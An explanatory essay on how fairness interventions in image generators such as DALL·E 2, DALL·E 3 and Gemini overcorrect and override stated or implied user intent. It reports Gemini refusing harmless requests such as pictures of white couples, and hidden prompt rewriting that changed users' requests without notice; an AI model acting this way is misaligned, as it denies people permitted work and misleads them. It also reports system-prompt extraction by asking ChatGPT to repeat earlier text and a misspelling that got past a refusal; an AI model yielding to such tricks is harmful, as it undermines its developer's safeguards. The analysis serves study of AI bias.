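# Why fairness interventions in generative models overshoot and override user intent

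## Why image generators need a demographic default

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. These models reached the general public in 2022, and people now use them for illustrations, advertising and teaching material. When a user asks only for "a doctor", the picture still shows a person of some apparent gender, age and skin colour. Researchers soon found that these unrequested details tended to follow stereotypes. Developers responded with fairness interventions, which are changes to a model, or to the product around it, that alter how it depicts demographic groups. Some of these interventions changed people's gender or race even when the user or the historical record had already specified it, an error called overcorrection.

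### From prompt to picture

Developers can first affect who appears in generated images through the training data. They collect captioned images, mostly from the web, and filter them to keep those that look attractive and contain nothing explicit. These filters are themselves trained models, and they have side effects. *Stable Bias*, a 2023 audit of image generators by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, gives the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's 2022 generator. Filtering explicit images out of the training set made the model's bias worse, and OpenAI had to add a correction afterwards.

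Most early generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to an image in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and the model learns to remove the noise, using the caption as a guide. OpenAI later moved to another design for the image generator built into ChatGPT, which it describes as autoregressive (OpenAI, 2025), meaning that it produces an image piece by piece and predicts each piece from the text and the pieces before it. This difference probably matters less than one might expect for who appears in the picture, since both kinds of model learn which faces tend to go with which words.

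Developers then usually train the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as pictures that human raters liked. This fine-tuning is the second point of intervention, and it can shift demographics unintentionally. Luccioni and colleagues compared 11 popular systems built on Stable Diffusion, an openly published diffusion model, and the diversity of the pictures seemed to depend on how each developer had adapted it. Fine-tuning may also affect how attractive the people in the pictures look. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 generators. Human raters found the faces from all of them more attractive than photographs of real people, though no prompt mentioned looks. Tuning towards pictures that users like is a plausible cause, but the study could not separate its effect from that of differences in data and design.

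The remaining points of intervention come after the user enters a prompt. In many products, a language model rewrites the prompt before the image generator receives it. OpenAI's developer guide states that this happens automatically and that developers can read the new version in a field named "revised_prompt". Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a help page for its cloud service, describes the same step. Rewriting takes little compute and no retraining, so a company can add a fairness rule here quickly.

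A diffusion model then generates the picture by starting from random noise and removing it over a few dozen steps. Because the starting noise is random, one prompt yields a different picture each time. At each step, the software typically makes two estimates, one that uses the prompt and one that ignores it, and exaggerates the difference between them. This is called guidance. A developer can also steer these steps towards, for instance, pictures of women, or shift the numerical encoding of the prompt before the first step.

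Output filters run last. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company screens requests before generation and checks the finished image before the user sees it. An output filter cannot edit an image, so it changes who appears only by withholding some of the results.

### Why an unstated trait still needs a value

A writer can mention "a boss" for a whole page without settling whether the boss is a man or a woman, but a photographic picture of the boss's face can't leave that open. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) discuss two ways of handling this difference in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*. One is to keep the picture as vague as the text, by drawing a stick figure or turning the person's back to the viewer. The other is to return a varied set of pictures that covers the possible readings, so that a request for "a boss"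 yields many different people. They expect the second to be more practical, because much verbal ambiguity has no visual equivalent. They add that both approaches must still show whatever the user did specify, so a request for eight tall buildings should produce eight buildings that the viewer can count.

For people, this gives three cases. An attribute is *stated* when the prompt names it, as gender is in "a woman mover helping with relocation". It is *implied* when the context determines it without naming it, as race and gender are in "the justices of the US Supreme Court in 1950", who were all white men. It is *open* when neither the words nor the facts determine it, as with gender in "a mover helping with relocation". Only the open case requires a default, and if the developer doesn't supply one, the model uses correlations in its training data.

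### What the defaults look like

The two best-known early studies measured this fallback with occupations. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by one of ten occupations, and generated 100 images for each. They assigned each image to the gender and race category it most resembled, using averages computed from photographs of people who had reported their own gender and race. By this measure, 99% of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56% of real ones in the United States. All the generated nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants were female. The method allowed only three racial categories (white, Black and Asian), so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but labelling is unlikely to explain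 a gap of 43 points.

Luccioni and colleagues studied pictures of 146 professions from three systems without labelling individual faces. They generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, sorted these into 24 clusters by visual similarity, and then checked which clusters the pictures of each profession fell into. In the middle fifth of professions, ranked by their share of women, 47% of US workers are women, but the clusters associated with the word "woman" held 32% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 23% from Stable Diffusion 2 and 6% from DALL·E 2. In the fifth of professions with the largest share of Black workers (22% on average), the clusters associated with "Black" held 17%, 16% and 4.5% of the pictures from the same three systems.

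The two teams disagree about DALL·E 2. Bianchi and colleagues saw a range of skin tones and genders in its pictures of occupations and credited OpenAI's safeguards. Luccioni and colleagues, in their larger count, found it the least diverse of the three systems. They note that they could not tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts, a problem for every audit of a closed product.

More recent models still have strong defaults, though these are no longer all the same. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 pictures with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 from four bare descriptions such as "a person". A classifier labelled 96% of the people white. In Gemini's pictures, 94% of the people were women, while in GPT's, 71% were men. The racial label is coarse, and a separate measurement found darker and more varied skin colour in Gemini's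 pictures than in GPT's, but neither set comes close to showing the range of people the word "person" covers.

Critics of such defaults usually appeal to representational harm, the harm a depiction does to a group by, for example, stereotyping, demeaning or erasing it. Allocational harm is the loss of a job, a loan or some other good, and Bianchi and colleagues argue that stereotyped pictures contribute to it too. Some experimental evidence suggests that generated faces affect how people judge real ones, at least where looks are concerned. Alvero and colleagues had 570 US adults assess job applicants, and those who had seen AI-generated faces chosen for their attractiveness rated the same real candidates lower for hireability and trustworthiness.

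### The model's distribution and the developer's target

Let *x* be a prompt and *a* be one value of an attribute, such as "woman" for gender. Then *p(a|x)*, the probability of *a* given *x*, is the share of pictures that would show *a* if someone ran *x* over and over with no fairness intervention. Auditors can only estimate this share from a sample. Gupta and Brown (2026) calculate in *Newer Is Not Fairer* that with 100 pictures per occupation, an estimate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

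The gender an image generator defaults to depends on the wording of the prompt and the number of people in the scene. Balestri found that GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 99% of the pictures for "a human being" but in only 28% for "someone", two phrases that most users would treat as interchangeable. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) ran prompts from university course material through the newer GPT Image 2. All 64 pictures of one person programming showed a man, but women made up 48% of the people in its pictures of groups programming. An auditor who tested only groups would have concluded that the model had no gender default worth correcting.

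The developer's target distribution, q(a|x), is the share of pictures that should show attribute value a when the prompt is x. A fairness intervention tries to move the model's output from its current distribution, p, towards q. A prompt that leaves the attribute open is compatible with several values of a, but one that states or implies the attribute is usually compatible with only one. Overcorrection occurs when q assigns positive probability to a value that x rules out.

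Any demographic target that ignores the prompt will override some users' requests, even if the developer doesn't intend it to. Suppose a company decides that every person in every picture should have an even chance of being a woman, and a user asks for the Supreme Court of 1950, whose nine justices were all men. If the software draws each figure independently, the chance that all nine come out as men is one in 512. Nobody designed the rule for prompts that already determine gender. It would not cause this error with "nine lawyers", which leaves gender open.

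Leaving p alone does not guarantee that users get what they ask for, either. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same scenes with an attribute left open, with the stereotypical value stated, and with the opposite value stated. Qwen-Image, an open model, drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and still drew a man in every sample when the prompt specified "a woman mover". In the scenes where its default was strongest, it followed 97% of requests that agreed with the stereotype and 54% of requests that went against it. These are hard cases by design, because the benchmark kept only scenes in which the model already leaned towards the stereotype. Even so, they show that p itself puts weight on values that the prompt excludes. Overcorrection produces the same mismatch, but for a different reason.

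Dai and colleagues also tried to weaken the defaults by rewriting prompts and by shifting the prompts' numerical encoding. When they supplied the relevant stereotype, the best settings raised a combined score for low bias and fidelity to the prompt by up to 9.5 points. When the software had to look up the stereotype itself, the gain was at most 2.9 points. So moving p in the right direction depends on reading x correctly, even where the attribute is open and overcorrection is not yet a danger.

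### Four targets for pictures of doctors

The right value of q for an open attribute is partly a moral question. In an essay for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Conitzer and Leben set out four answers for 100 pictures of US doctors. The US census uses five racial categories. Black Americans make up about 14% of the population and 6% of doctors. The right-hand column of the table below adds what a user would notice in a set of four pictures, if each is drawn independently.

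| Target | Black doctors in 100 pictures | Chance of at least one in a set of four |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for each category | 20 | 59% |
| Share of the population | 14 | 45% |
| Share of the profession | 6 | 22% |
| No correction | perhaps fewer than 6 | perhaps below 22% |

Equal probability assumes that each category deserves the same visibility whatever its size. Conitzer and Leben mention one possible defense, that it compensates for historical unfairness. OpenAI once included equal probability in its instructions for DALL·E 3. The approach overrepresents small groups. With five categories, a group that forms 1% of the population would make up 20% of the doctors shown. The shares also depend on who draws up the list of categories, since splitting one of the five in two would reduce each category's share from a fifth to a sixth.

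Using population shares as the default means assuming that in a just society each profession would mirror the public, and that pictures should show that society rather than the present one. A teacher who wants every pupil to be able to imagine becoming a doctor has a good reason to prefer this default. But the developer still has to choose a population, and American proportions make little sense for a user in Lagos or Seoul.

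A default can instead match the demographics of the profession, so that pictures of doctors reflect who works as a doctor. A news editor might want this, and so might anyone who thinks a software company shouldn't depict a society that does not exist. The claim that models "amplify" stereotypes also relies on this standard, since amplification here means departing from the labour statistics. The obvious objection is that matching the profession carries forward the results of past exclusion. A practical problem is that the statistics rarely supply one number. For "cleaners", Gupta and Brown found that women made up about 29% of janitors and 89% of housekeeping cleaners, and they settled on a weighted average of 46%, with a warning. The choice of country also matters. *BAFIS* (2026), a framework for assessing occupational bias, reports no increase in bias relative to German labour statistics,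 whereas earlier work had found one relative to American figures.

Making no correction means setting q equal to p. Defenders of this choice can argue that visibly biased pictures expose flaws in the training data that a correction would hide. Conitzer and Leben take this argument seriously, but they also point out that Black doctors may be even rarer in the image data than in hospitals. Filtering and fine-tuning also shape p, so it is not a plain record of the data, and a company that declines to correct has still made the decisions that produced p.

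Conitzer and Leben think that the population share and the share of the profession are the best targets if a developer intervenes at all. They call equal probability a form of overcorrecting, but they use the word more loosely than it is defined above. Twenty Black doctors in 100 pictures may be too many or too few, but none of them contradicts a request for "a doctor". If the user writes "a Black doctor", the only acceptable share is 100%, and a system that still applied one of the three numerical targets would get the doctor's race wrong in 80, 86 or 94 pictures out of 100.

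## DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3: words added to users' prompts

OpenAI has used at least two of these targets. In 2022, it tried to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people match the world's population. By December 2023, it was instructing ChatGPT to give every descent an equal chance in the prompts it wrote for DALL·E 3, the next model. Both times, OpenAI pursued the target mainly by changing the words that reached the image generator, and outsiders had to work out much of the method themselves.

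### The July 2022 change

A limited group of testers got access to DALL·E 2 in April 2022, and some reported biased pictures. On 18 July, OpenAI announced a "new technique" that would make the model's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". OpenAI applied it "at the system level", meaning in the software around the model, whenever a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". A second post that month, *DALL·E now available in beta*, gave the same condition with "CEO" as the example.

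OpenAI's "does not specify" condition protects only attributes that the user has stated, even though it seems to limit the intervention to open ones. A prompt for "a medieval pope" states neither a race nor a gender, but the context fixes the gender. Read literally, the condition applies to that prompt just as it does to "firefighter", so the intervention could override implied attributes from the start.

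The only evidence OpenAI offered was a single number. In an internal evaluation, users were "12x more likely" to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds once the technique was running. The company gave no baseline and no sample size. If 1% of users had said so before, then 12% said so afterwards; if 8% had, then 96% did. (The starting figure can't have been much above 8%, because twelve times anything larger exceeds 100%.)

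The number also measures only perceived variety. It doesn't measure whether the mix of people was close to that of the world's population, which was the stated goal, or whether the pictures still matched the prompts. A system that drew a young woman for half of all requests for a "grandfather" might have scored just as well.

### How unfinished sentences exposed the method

OpenAI did not describe the technique, but users found it within days by giving DALL·E 2 unfinished sentences. The prompt "a person holding a sign that says" leaves out the sign's text, so if software adds a word to the end, the image model is likely to draw that word on the sign. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research used this prompt and got a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022). A pixel-art version of the prompt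 produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE", and a stick-figure version produced a man above the caption "BLACK MALE". Jamie Simon, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that generated pictures rarely contain coherent text unless the prompt supplies it. Even a few such pictures are therefore fairly strong evidence that words were being added to prompts.

The writer Andy Baio had posted a similar experiment on the day of the announcement, as Offert and Phan (2022) recount in *A Sign That Spells*, a humanities critique of DALL·E 2. His prompt was "a sign that spells", and the pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa" and "Asian". Baio hadn't asked for a person, and Zhang's stick figure needed no race, so the check for underspecified people apparently triggered on prompts that didn't call for a race or gender. OpenAI later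 documented the same fault in DALL·E 3.

A company spokesperson then confirmed the outline to New Scientist, saying that the system modified prompts if they were "underspecified", by adding a race and a gender "with weights based on the world's population". The system therefore detected when a prompt described a person without these attributes, drew values for them at random, and added the matching words to the prompt. Of the four targets for pictures of doctors, this matches the population share, with the whole world as the population. The rule ignores profession, so about half of all firefighters pictured would be women. It also ignores place, unless the user's words count as specifying a race.

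Nobody outside OpenAI could check the models' weights. New Scientist asked for access to run its own tests, and the company declined. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told the magazine that this secrecy made it hard for the public to judge how much bias the models had inherited.

Later audits suggest that OpenAI did not apply the technique everywhere. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, collected DALL·E 2 pictures through OpenAI's API. They took 50 pictures with people in them for each occupation, and in 72% of the occupations no picture showed a Black person. World-population weights are very unlikely to produce that result, since even if "Black" had carried a weight of only 10%, a set of 50 would contain no Black person only about once in 200 tries. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) found Black people in just 2% of DALL·E 2's occupational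 portraits, compared with 5% of Stable Diffusion's and 9% of Midjourney's.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI added the words only in its own web application, not through the API, though the company never said so. This might also explain why Bianchi and colleagues disagreed with Luccioni and colleagues about how varied the workers in DALL·E 2's images were.

The audit by Naik and Nushi also suggests how well added words work when they do reach the model, because they added such words to prompts by hand. This mostly worked, but at least 9% of the pictures for "black mail carrier" and "black crane operator" still showed white people, and about 5% of the pictures for prompts such as "male childcare worker" showed women. Adding a word for one attribute could also shift another. When they changed "announcer" to "female announcer", the pictures showed mostly women of East Asian descent,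 though the prompt didn't specify ethnicity.

### Did OpenAI fix the model or the user?

The harshest critics, Offert and Phan, wrote that OpenAI had put words in the user's mouth and "did not fix the model but the user". They saw this as a change in what developers hold responsible for bias. A company that edits prompts, rather than conceding that its model is deficient and retraining it, treats the model as a finished record of visual culture and the user's request as the part that needs repair. They also argued that whiteness is such a persistent default in these models that only something as blunt as random, hidden keywords could interrupt it. The fix looked self-serving to them because it coincided with DALL·E 2's commercial launch.

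Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told New Scientist that the change was "a sticking plaster" that made the system seem less biased but left the society that had produced the training data as it was.

Casey Fiesler, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, gave the fix qualified support in The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*, published that September. She agreed that it was a band-aid and that DALL·E itself was still biased, but thought it "better than nothing" because people see only the pictures, not the model. She asked those who wanted AI to reflect reality what was wrong with reflecting a better world.

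Fiesler seems right about the firefighters. If the worry is what millions of people see, more varied pictures reduce the harm, whichever part of the software makes them varied. Wachter's objection would apply to almost any technical fix, including a better training set, since none changes society. The complaint about the effect on users is harder to answer, because people whose prompts are changed without notice can't tell whether an odd result comes from the model, their own wording or a hidden edit, and so can't easily correct it.

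Adding words for race and gender also leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Bianchi and colleagues still found other stereotypes on the first page of DALL·E 2's results. Given "a disabled woman leading a meeting", it drew a visibly disabled woman listening to someone else lead. The problem disappeared when they replaced "disabled" with "blonde". Houses next to "an African man" looked more worn than houses next to "an American man", and "a happy couple" always appeared to be a man and a woman. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had addressed occupations because researchers had studied occupational bias most.

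Offert and Phan (2024) show in a revised version of *A sign that spells* that DALL·E 2 was still writing fragments of added keywords on signs in October 2023. Their prompt about a lawyer produced a garbled "East Asia".

### DALL·E 3: ChatGPT writes the prompt

With DALL·E 3, OpenAI built this patch into the product. Users typed a request to ChatGPT, and GPT-4, the language model behind it, wrote the prompts for the image generator. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, a safety report dated 3 October 2023, explains that the company tuned this step to add interesting details to vague requests. The same step removed the names of public figures, replaced branded objects with generic ones and gave people "specific attributes". A user who noticed a changed prompt therefore couldn't tell which of these purposes had led to the change.

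With DALL·E 3, users could read the rewritten prompt by clicking on the picture, as Willison (2023) notes in *Now add a walrus*, an early account of using the model. This made the sign trick unnecessary, and the trick also stopped working. In December 2023, Offert and Phan asked for a lawyer holding a sign, with nothing between the quotation marks where the sign's text would go. ChatGPT rewrote the prompt to ask for a "young East Asian male lawyer" holding a blank white sign.

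In an early trial of DALL·E 3, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, and OpenAI responded by tuning ChatGPT to "specify more diverse descriptions of people". The trial's pictures partly reflect what the testers asked for, but OpenAI describes the same three tendencies as the model's default. The female default is surprising because DALL·E 2 drew men in 70% of Naik and Nushi's pictures of "a person". One possible cause is that OpenAI had loosened its filters for sexual content, which had been removing a disproportionate number of pictures of women, though the company doesn't itself make this connection.

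OpenAI had also changed its target and no longer spoke of the world's population. It had "consciously chosen" to show groups more diversely where the prompt left their composition open. It conceded, with unusual candor for a company document, that the result might not match the make-up of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region".

### Grounding and over-grounding

OpenAI calls a prompt "grounded" when it contains enough detail to determine what the picture should show. "A cat dancing to music" is poorly grounded, while "an orange cat dancing to calypso music" is better. The company reasoned that if a rewriter fills in missing details, the image model's defaults determine less of the picture. GPT-4 was supposed to change a prompt only if it was ungrounded.

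Describing only some of the people in a scene isn't enough, because the image model can apply one person's stated ethnicity to someone else. In one of the system card's examples, the prompt put a woman with a violin beside a man with a guitar and gave an ethnicity only for the man. When the prompt described him as "Asian", the violinist also came out looking Asian, but describing him as "African" didn't affect her appearance.

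Filling gaps also caused errors, which OpenAI calls over-grounding. Early versions of the rewriter changed details the user had supplied and added details the scene didn't need. Sometimes they put people into scenes that had none, or gave human traits to things that weren't human. In one case, the subject was tiny potato kings ruling a kingdom of potato farms. One version of the prompt mentioned only potatoes, while another put a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin among the potato citizens, next to a young white woman with freckles, and the picture changed accordingly.

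This is more clearly an error than most cases of overcorrection, because no theory of fair representation justifies adding a Filipino man to a crowd of potatoes. The rewriter had apparently learned to specify descent for characters without first checking whether they were people. Baio's and Zhang's signs suggest that DALL·E 2's check, probably a much simpler piece of software, had failed in much the same way a year earlier.

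Even a correct addition to a prompt can change more of the image than intended. OpenAI compared two prompts about an elderly gentleman reading a newspaper in a park, identical except that one called him Japanese. The added word changed both the man and the blurred background behind him. If a user had a particular park in mind, the addition would have replaced it.

Some prompts could also bypass the rewriter's "diversity enrichment". OpenAI's example is a prompt about two bank employees holding signs that say "we the people". OpenAI also warns that automatic rewriting may alter a prompt's meaning, introduce its own biases and go against what individual users want. The company therefore knew about the main risk of overcorrection when it released the product.

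### The configuration that OpenAI released

The system card also records which alternatives OpenAI tested. The company either left the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's words, as it was or tuned it for diversity. It also tested a second rewriting step, in which either GPT-4 or a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5, an older and smaller model, revised ChatGPT's prompt before it went to DALL·E 3. Each score is an average accuracy over several tasks that capture what OpenAI calls its "idealized behavior".

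| Second rewriting step | Untuned system prompt | Tuned system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 (released) |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

Tuning the system prompt added 3.2 points, and a second step would have added another 11 to 13. OpenAI released the version with tuned instructions and no second step, which achieved about a fifth of the improvement possible from the worst configuration to the best. A version with untuned instructions and a second step would have scored about 7 points higher than the released one.

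OpenAI chose a quicker and simpler method over one it had measured as more accurate by its own standard, citing latency, complexity, performance and user experience. A delay on each request is a serious problem for a consumer product. OpenAI doesn't list cost as a reason, although an extra call to a language model for every picture also costs money.

It is less clear how the extra points would have changed the images. OpenAI warns that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other, and it doesn't break them down by type of error. It says its demographic evaluations checked whether the rewriter added gender and race to prompts "that should be modified in this manner", and in what proportions. If the scores come from tests like these, a rewriter could score well even if it also added race to prompts it should have left alone. The best configuration might have produced fewer potato citizens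 with human faces, or it might only have produced more varied veterinarians, the subject of one of the system card's before-and-after comparisons.

### The diversity rule, clause by clause

The system card doesn't include the tuned instructions, but users soon got ChatGPT to repeat them. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* published one version and noted that different accounts received identical text, which would be unlikely if ChatGPT had invented it. Willison, who reproduced the leak himself in October 2023, said that language models are very good at repeating text from earlier in a conversation, and that he knew of no leaked prompt that had turned out to be false. OpenAI hadn't officially confirmed the text when The Decoder published it, but it is very probably genuine.

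In December 2023, Leben extracted a later version by asking ChatGPT to repeat everything above his message. The text was dated 16 December, and its eighth rule covered pictures of people. Conitzer and Leben quote most of it, and a copy on OpenAI's developer forum includes some lines they omit.

The rule's first clause requires ChatGPT to include "DESCENT and GENDER for EACH person using direct terms". This makes sense because an undescribed person can take on the attributes of a neighbour, as in the violinist example. But in 2022, DALL·E 2's software was supposed to act only when a prompt left race or gender unspecified, whereas this clause applies to every person in every picture. A capable language model would presumably keep "a Black doctor" Black anyway, but the clause gives it no reason to avoid specifying descent or gender when the context already implies them.

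Next comes the instruction to "Adjust only human descriptions". This looks like a patch for the potato problem, though OpenAI hasn't said so.

The choices are then supposed to be "grounded in reality". Taken alone, the phrase could have protected implied attributes, such as the gender and race of the Supreme Court justices of 1950. But the rule's only example of it is that all the people in a given occupation "should not be the same gender or race". "Supreme Court justice" is an occupation, so a language model that followed the example would vary the gender and race of the 1950 justices. Whoever wrote the rule was probably thinking of present-day nurses and software developers, for whom the example is accurate.

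The clause on probability is the most specific and the hardest to defend. Under it, ChatGPT must use "all possible different DESCENTS with EQUAL probability", with six examples: Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. These groups aren't equal in size in any country, so the clause conflicts with the demand for realism a few lines earlier. The list also includes the group that the model already overrepresented twice, because "Caucasian" and "White" mean the same thing in ordinary American usage. It omits East Asians, who make up about a fifth of humanity.

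If ChatGPT followed the clause exactly, it would rarely draw an all-white group of four. Suppose a user asks for a picture of four people, the rule applies, and ChatGPT picks one of the six labels at random, independently for each person. Two of the six labels mean white, so each person is white with probability 1/3, and all four are white with probability (1/3)^4 = 1/81, or about 1.2%. With the duplicate label removed, the figure falls to (1/5)^4, or 0.16%. People can disagree about whether 1.2% is too low for "four friends at a café", but all US senators in 1850 were white, so a picture of "four US senators in 1850" would get race wrong about 99 times in 100, without counting errors in gender.

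This is an illustration, not an estimate of what DALL·E 3 did. The six labels were only examples, and ChatGPT went beyond them, as the "young East Asian male lawyer" shows. Language models also don't draw independently from a list. An undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, contains a real rewrite of a programmer's request for a happy child named Kate making pizza with her friends. The rewritten prompt described a Caucasian girl with a Hispanic boy, a South Asian girl, a Black boy and a Middle-Eastern girl. Five independent draws from six labels would all differ only about 9% of the time.

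One example can't establish a pattern, but here the rewriter seems to have dealt the labels out, one to each child. An instruction about probabilities, which should show up as variety across many pictures, had become a recipe for the contents of a single picture. Nothing in the request contradicts the result, so it isn't overcorrection in the strict sense. It is still a narrow idea of what a group of friends looks like. (The same rewrite says that the girl "shall remain anonymous", apparently because the rule about real people's names had caught Kate.)

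Replies in the thread disagreed about whether this matters. One participant called the rewriting less bad than the alternative, and another pointed out that users could state the ethnicity they wanted. A third admitted that the rule produced oddities such as a South Asian dark elf but thought this "a small and hilarious price to pay". The programmer mainly asked OpenAI to publish the behaviour so that customers could decide whether they wanted it.

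The December rule also bans the words "various" and "diverse". The October version had allowed them for groups of more than three people and had no clause on equal probability, so OpenAI made the rule stricter within about two months. The ban has a technical justification. Bianchi and colleagues had tried adding "from diverse cultures" to prompts for Stable Diffusion. This helped with software developers, but pictures of "a terrorist" still showed people with darker skin and Middle Eastern features. They guessed that the model associated "diverse" with being different from a white American norm. Concrete labels avoid this problem, but they also leave the whole decision to the language model. Once it has written "South Asian", the image generator has little room to apply what it learned in training about what fits the scene.

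Only two short sentences protect users, and both appear in the October text and in the forum's copy of the later one. The first bars ChatGPT from altering "memes, fictional character origins, or unseen people", a list that omits historical events, named places and real institutions. The second, "Maintain the original prompt's intent", is general enough to cover all of these, but ChatGPT has to weigh it against capitalized instructions about EACH person and EQUAL probability.

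In practice, the software sometimes added an ethnicity to prompts about fictional characters too, at least in Microsoft's version of the product. Bing Image Creator also ran on DALL·E 3, and in October and November 2023 users began to find the words "ethnically ambiguous" written in their pictures. Know Your Meme's *Ethnically Ambiguous AI Prompt Injection* collects the cases. In the best known, a user asked for a meme in which people point swords at Homer Simpson, whose appearance is already well known, and a misspelled version of the phrase appeared in the picture. The phrase isn't in the rule extracted from ChatGPT, so it may have come from Microsoft.

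### The rule disappears

About a month after Leben's extraction, Conitzer found that the rule was no longer in ChatGPT's instructions. Conitzer and Leben reproduce pictures from January 2024 of "a bunch of basketball players" and "a bunch of scientists" hanging out, and they describe the effects of the removal as obvious. They don't know why OpenAI removed the rule, and the company hasn't explained. The instructions of 15 February 2024 dealt mostly with artists' styles, real people's likenesses and copyrighted characters, and Conitzer and Leben connect this focus with the lawsuits OpenAI was facing. Complaints from users may also have contributed to the removal. The public row over Google's Gemini can't have contributed, because it began in February, after the rule was removed.

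OpenAI may also have moved the rule somewhere less visible, but tests from that spring make this less likely. For *Rendering misrepresentation*, a Brookings Institution article, Baum and Villasenor (2024) asked DALL·E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times in March and April 2024. All 20 pictures showed someone who appeared to be a young white man. The rewritten prompts described tailored suits and city skylines but never mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, so the image model had added those itself.

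Groups were a partial exception. When the request was for "a group of rich people", ChatGPT sometimes wrote "a diverse group", even though the December rule had banned the word "diverse". Slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures then showed some range of skin tones. When the request was just for "rich people", the rewrite typically didn't mention diversity, and the pictures generally lacked it. Baum and Villasenor suspected a filter that reacts to certain phrases, though an outside observer couldn't distinguish that from a tendency of the language model. When they added "diverse and representative" to a prompt themselves, the pictures became more varied, so users could still get variety by asking for it.

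## Google Gemini's images of people, February 2024

Google made the most public mistake of this kind soon after OpenAI dropped its diversity rule. On 1 February 2024, it added image generation to its chatbot Bard, which it renamed Gemini a week later. Within three weeks, users were posting its pictures of Black Vikings and of Asian soldiers in Nazi-style uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, apologised the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), the company's main account of what happened.

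Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said on 26 February that he hoped to have the feature back within weeks. Six months later, on 28 August 2024, Google announced that Gemini would draw people again with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying subscribers writing in English. It would not draw children or photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. In the announcement, Google mentioned better evaluation sets and more adversarial testing but gave no error rates.

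Imagen 2 generated the faulty images, as Raghavan states. Some papers wrongly attribute them to Imagen 3, which Google didn't unveil until May.

Google's push for variety seems to have weakened a great deal since then. Balestri's 2026 audit used bare prompts, the kind for which Google had once wanted a range of people. The overall share of white people in the audit implies that at least 92% of the people in the later Gemini model's pictures were white, if that model supplied half of the total.

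### The pictures and the refusals

When asked for a photo of a German soldier in 1943, Gemini could return images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-like uniforms, and when asked for the pope, it could return a non-white one, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024). Gizmodo reported images of Black Vikings, and users posted images of Founding Fathers who weren't white. Most of the evidence consists of screenshots that users chose to share, so it shows that the errors happened but not how often.

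The examples also differ in how firmly the context determines the answer. The Founding Fathers were particular people, all of them white men, so any other picture is wrong. A pope must be a man, but a future pope could be Black. The German army included a legion of Indian volunteers, but they were a tiny fraction of an army of millions, and nobody who asks for a typical German soldier is asking about them. A prompt can therefore imply an attribute by making one value overwhelmingly likely rather than certain, and a set of four pictures that mostly shows exceptions still misinforms the viewer.

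The refusals mostly concerned white people. The New York Times reported that Gemini drew Chinese and Black couples on request but refused to draw white ones, with the message that it couldn't generate people of specific ethnicities or skin tones. The newspaper also reported that one user got the pictures of soldiers by misspelling "soldier" after Gemini refused his first request. Both the refusal and the pictures resulted from faults that Google soon admitted.

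### Google's two faults

According to Raghavan, Google tuned the feature to avoid familiar failures of image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted it to work for users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom," "a white veterinarian with a dog," or people in a particular cultural or historical context should get exactly that.

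Google's standard rightly distinguished between attributes that a prompt states, implies or leaves open. Raghavan doesn't explain what mix of people the company wanted when a prompt left attributes open. "A range" could mean a mix that matches the world's population, equal shares for each group or more than one group in any proportion.

The first fault was that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Google had a target distribution for football players and dog walkers, and the software also applied it to the Founding Fathers. OpenAI's December 2023 rule for DALL·E 3 had created a risk of the same error.

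The second fault, Raghavan writes, was that "over time" the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it misread them as sensitive. It is unclear what "over time" means here, because a released model doesn't change unless its developer changes it, and the feature had been public for only three weeks. He may mean that the model grew more cautious over successive rounds of tuning, perhaps before the launch. He also doesn't say which model he means. Imagen 2 produced the pictures, so the written refusals probably came from the language model that handled the conversation.

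Overcorrection and excessive refusal need different fixes. A request for "a white couple" already specifies race, so a rule about adding variety has no role. Gemini failed there by wrongly refusing, and the fix is to loosen its criteria for refusal. For the Founding Fathers, the system has to recognise that the context already determines who should appear. Loosening refusals would not fix that problem and might expose more of it, as happened when a misspelled request for a soldier got past the refusal.

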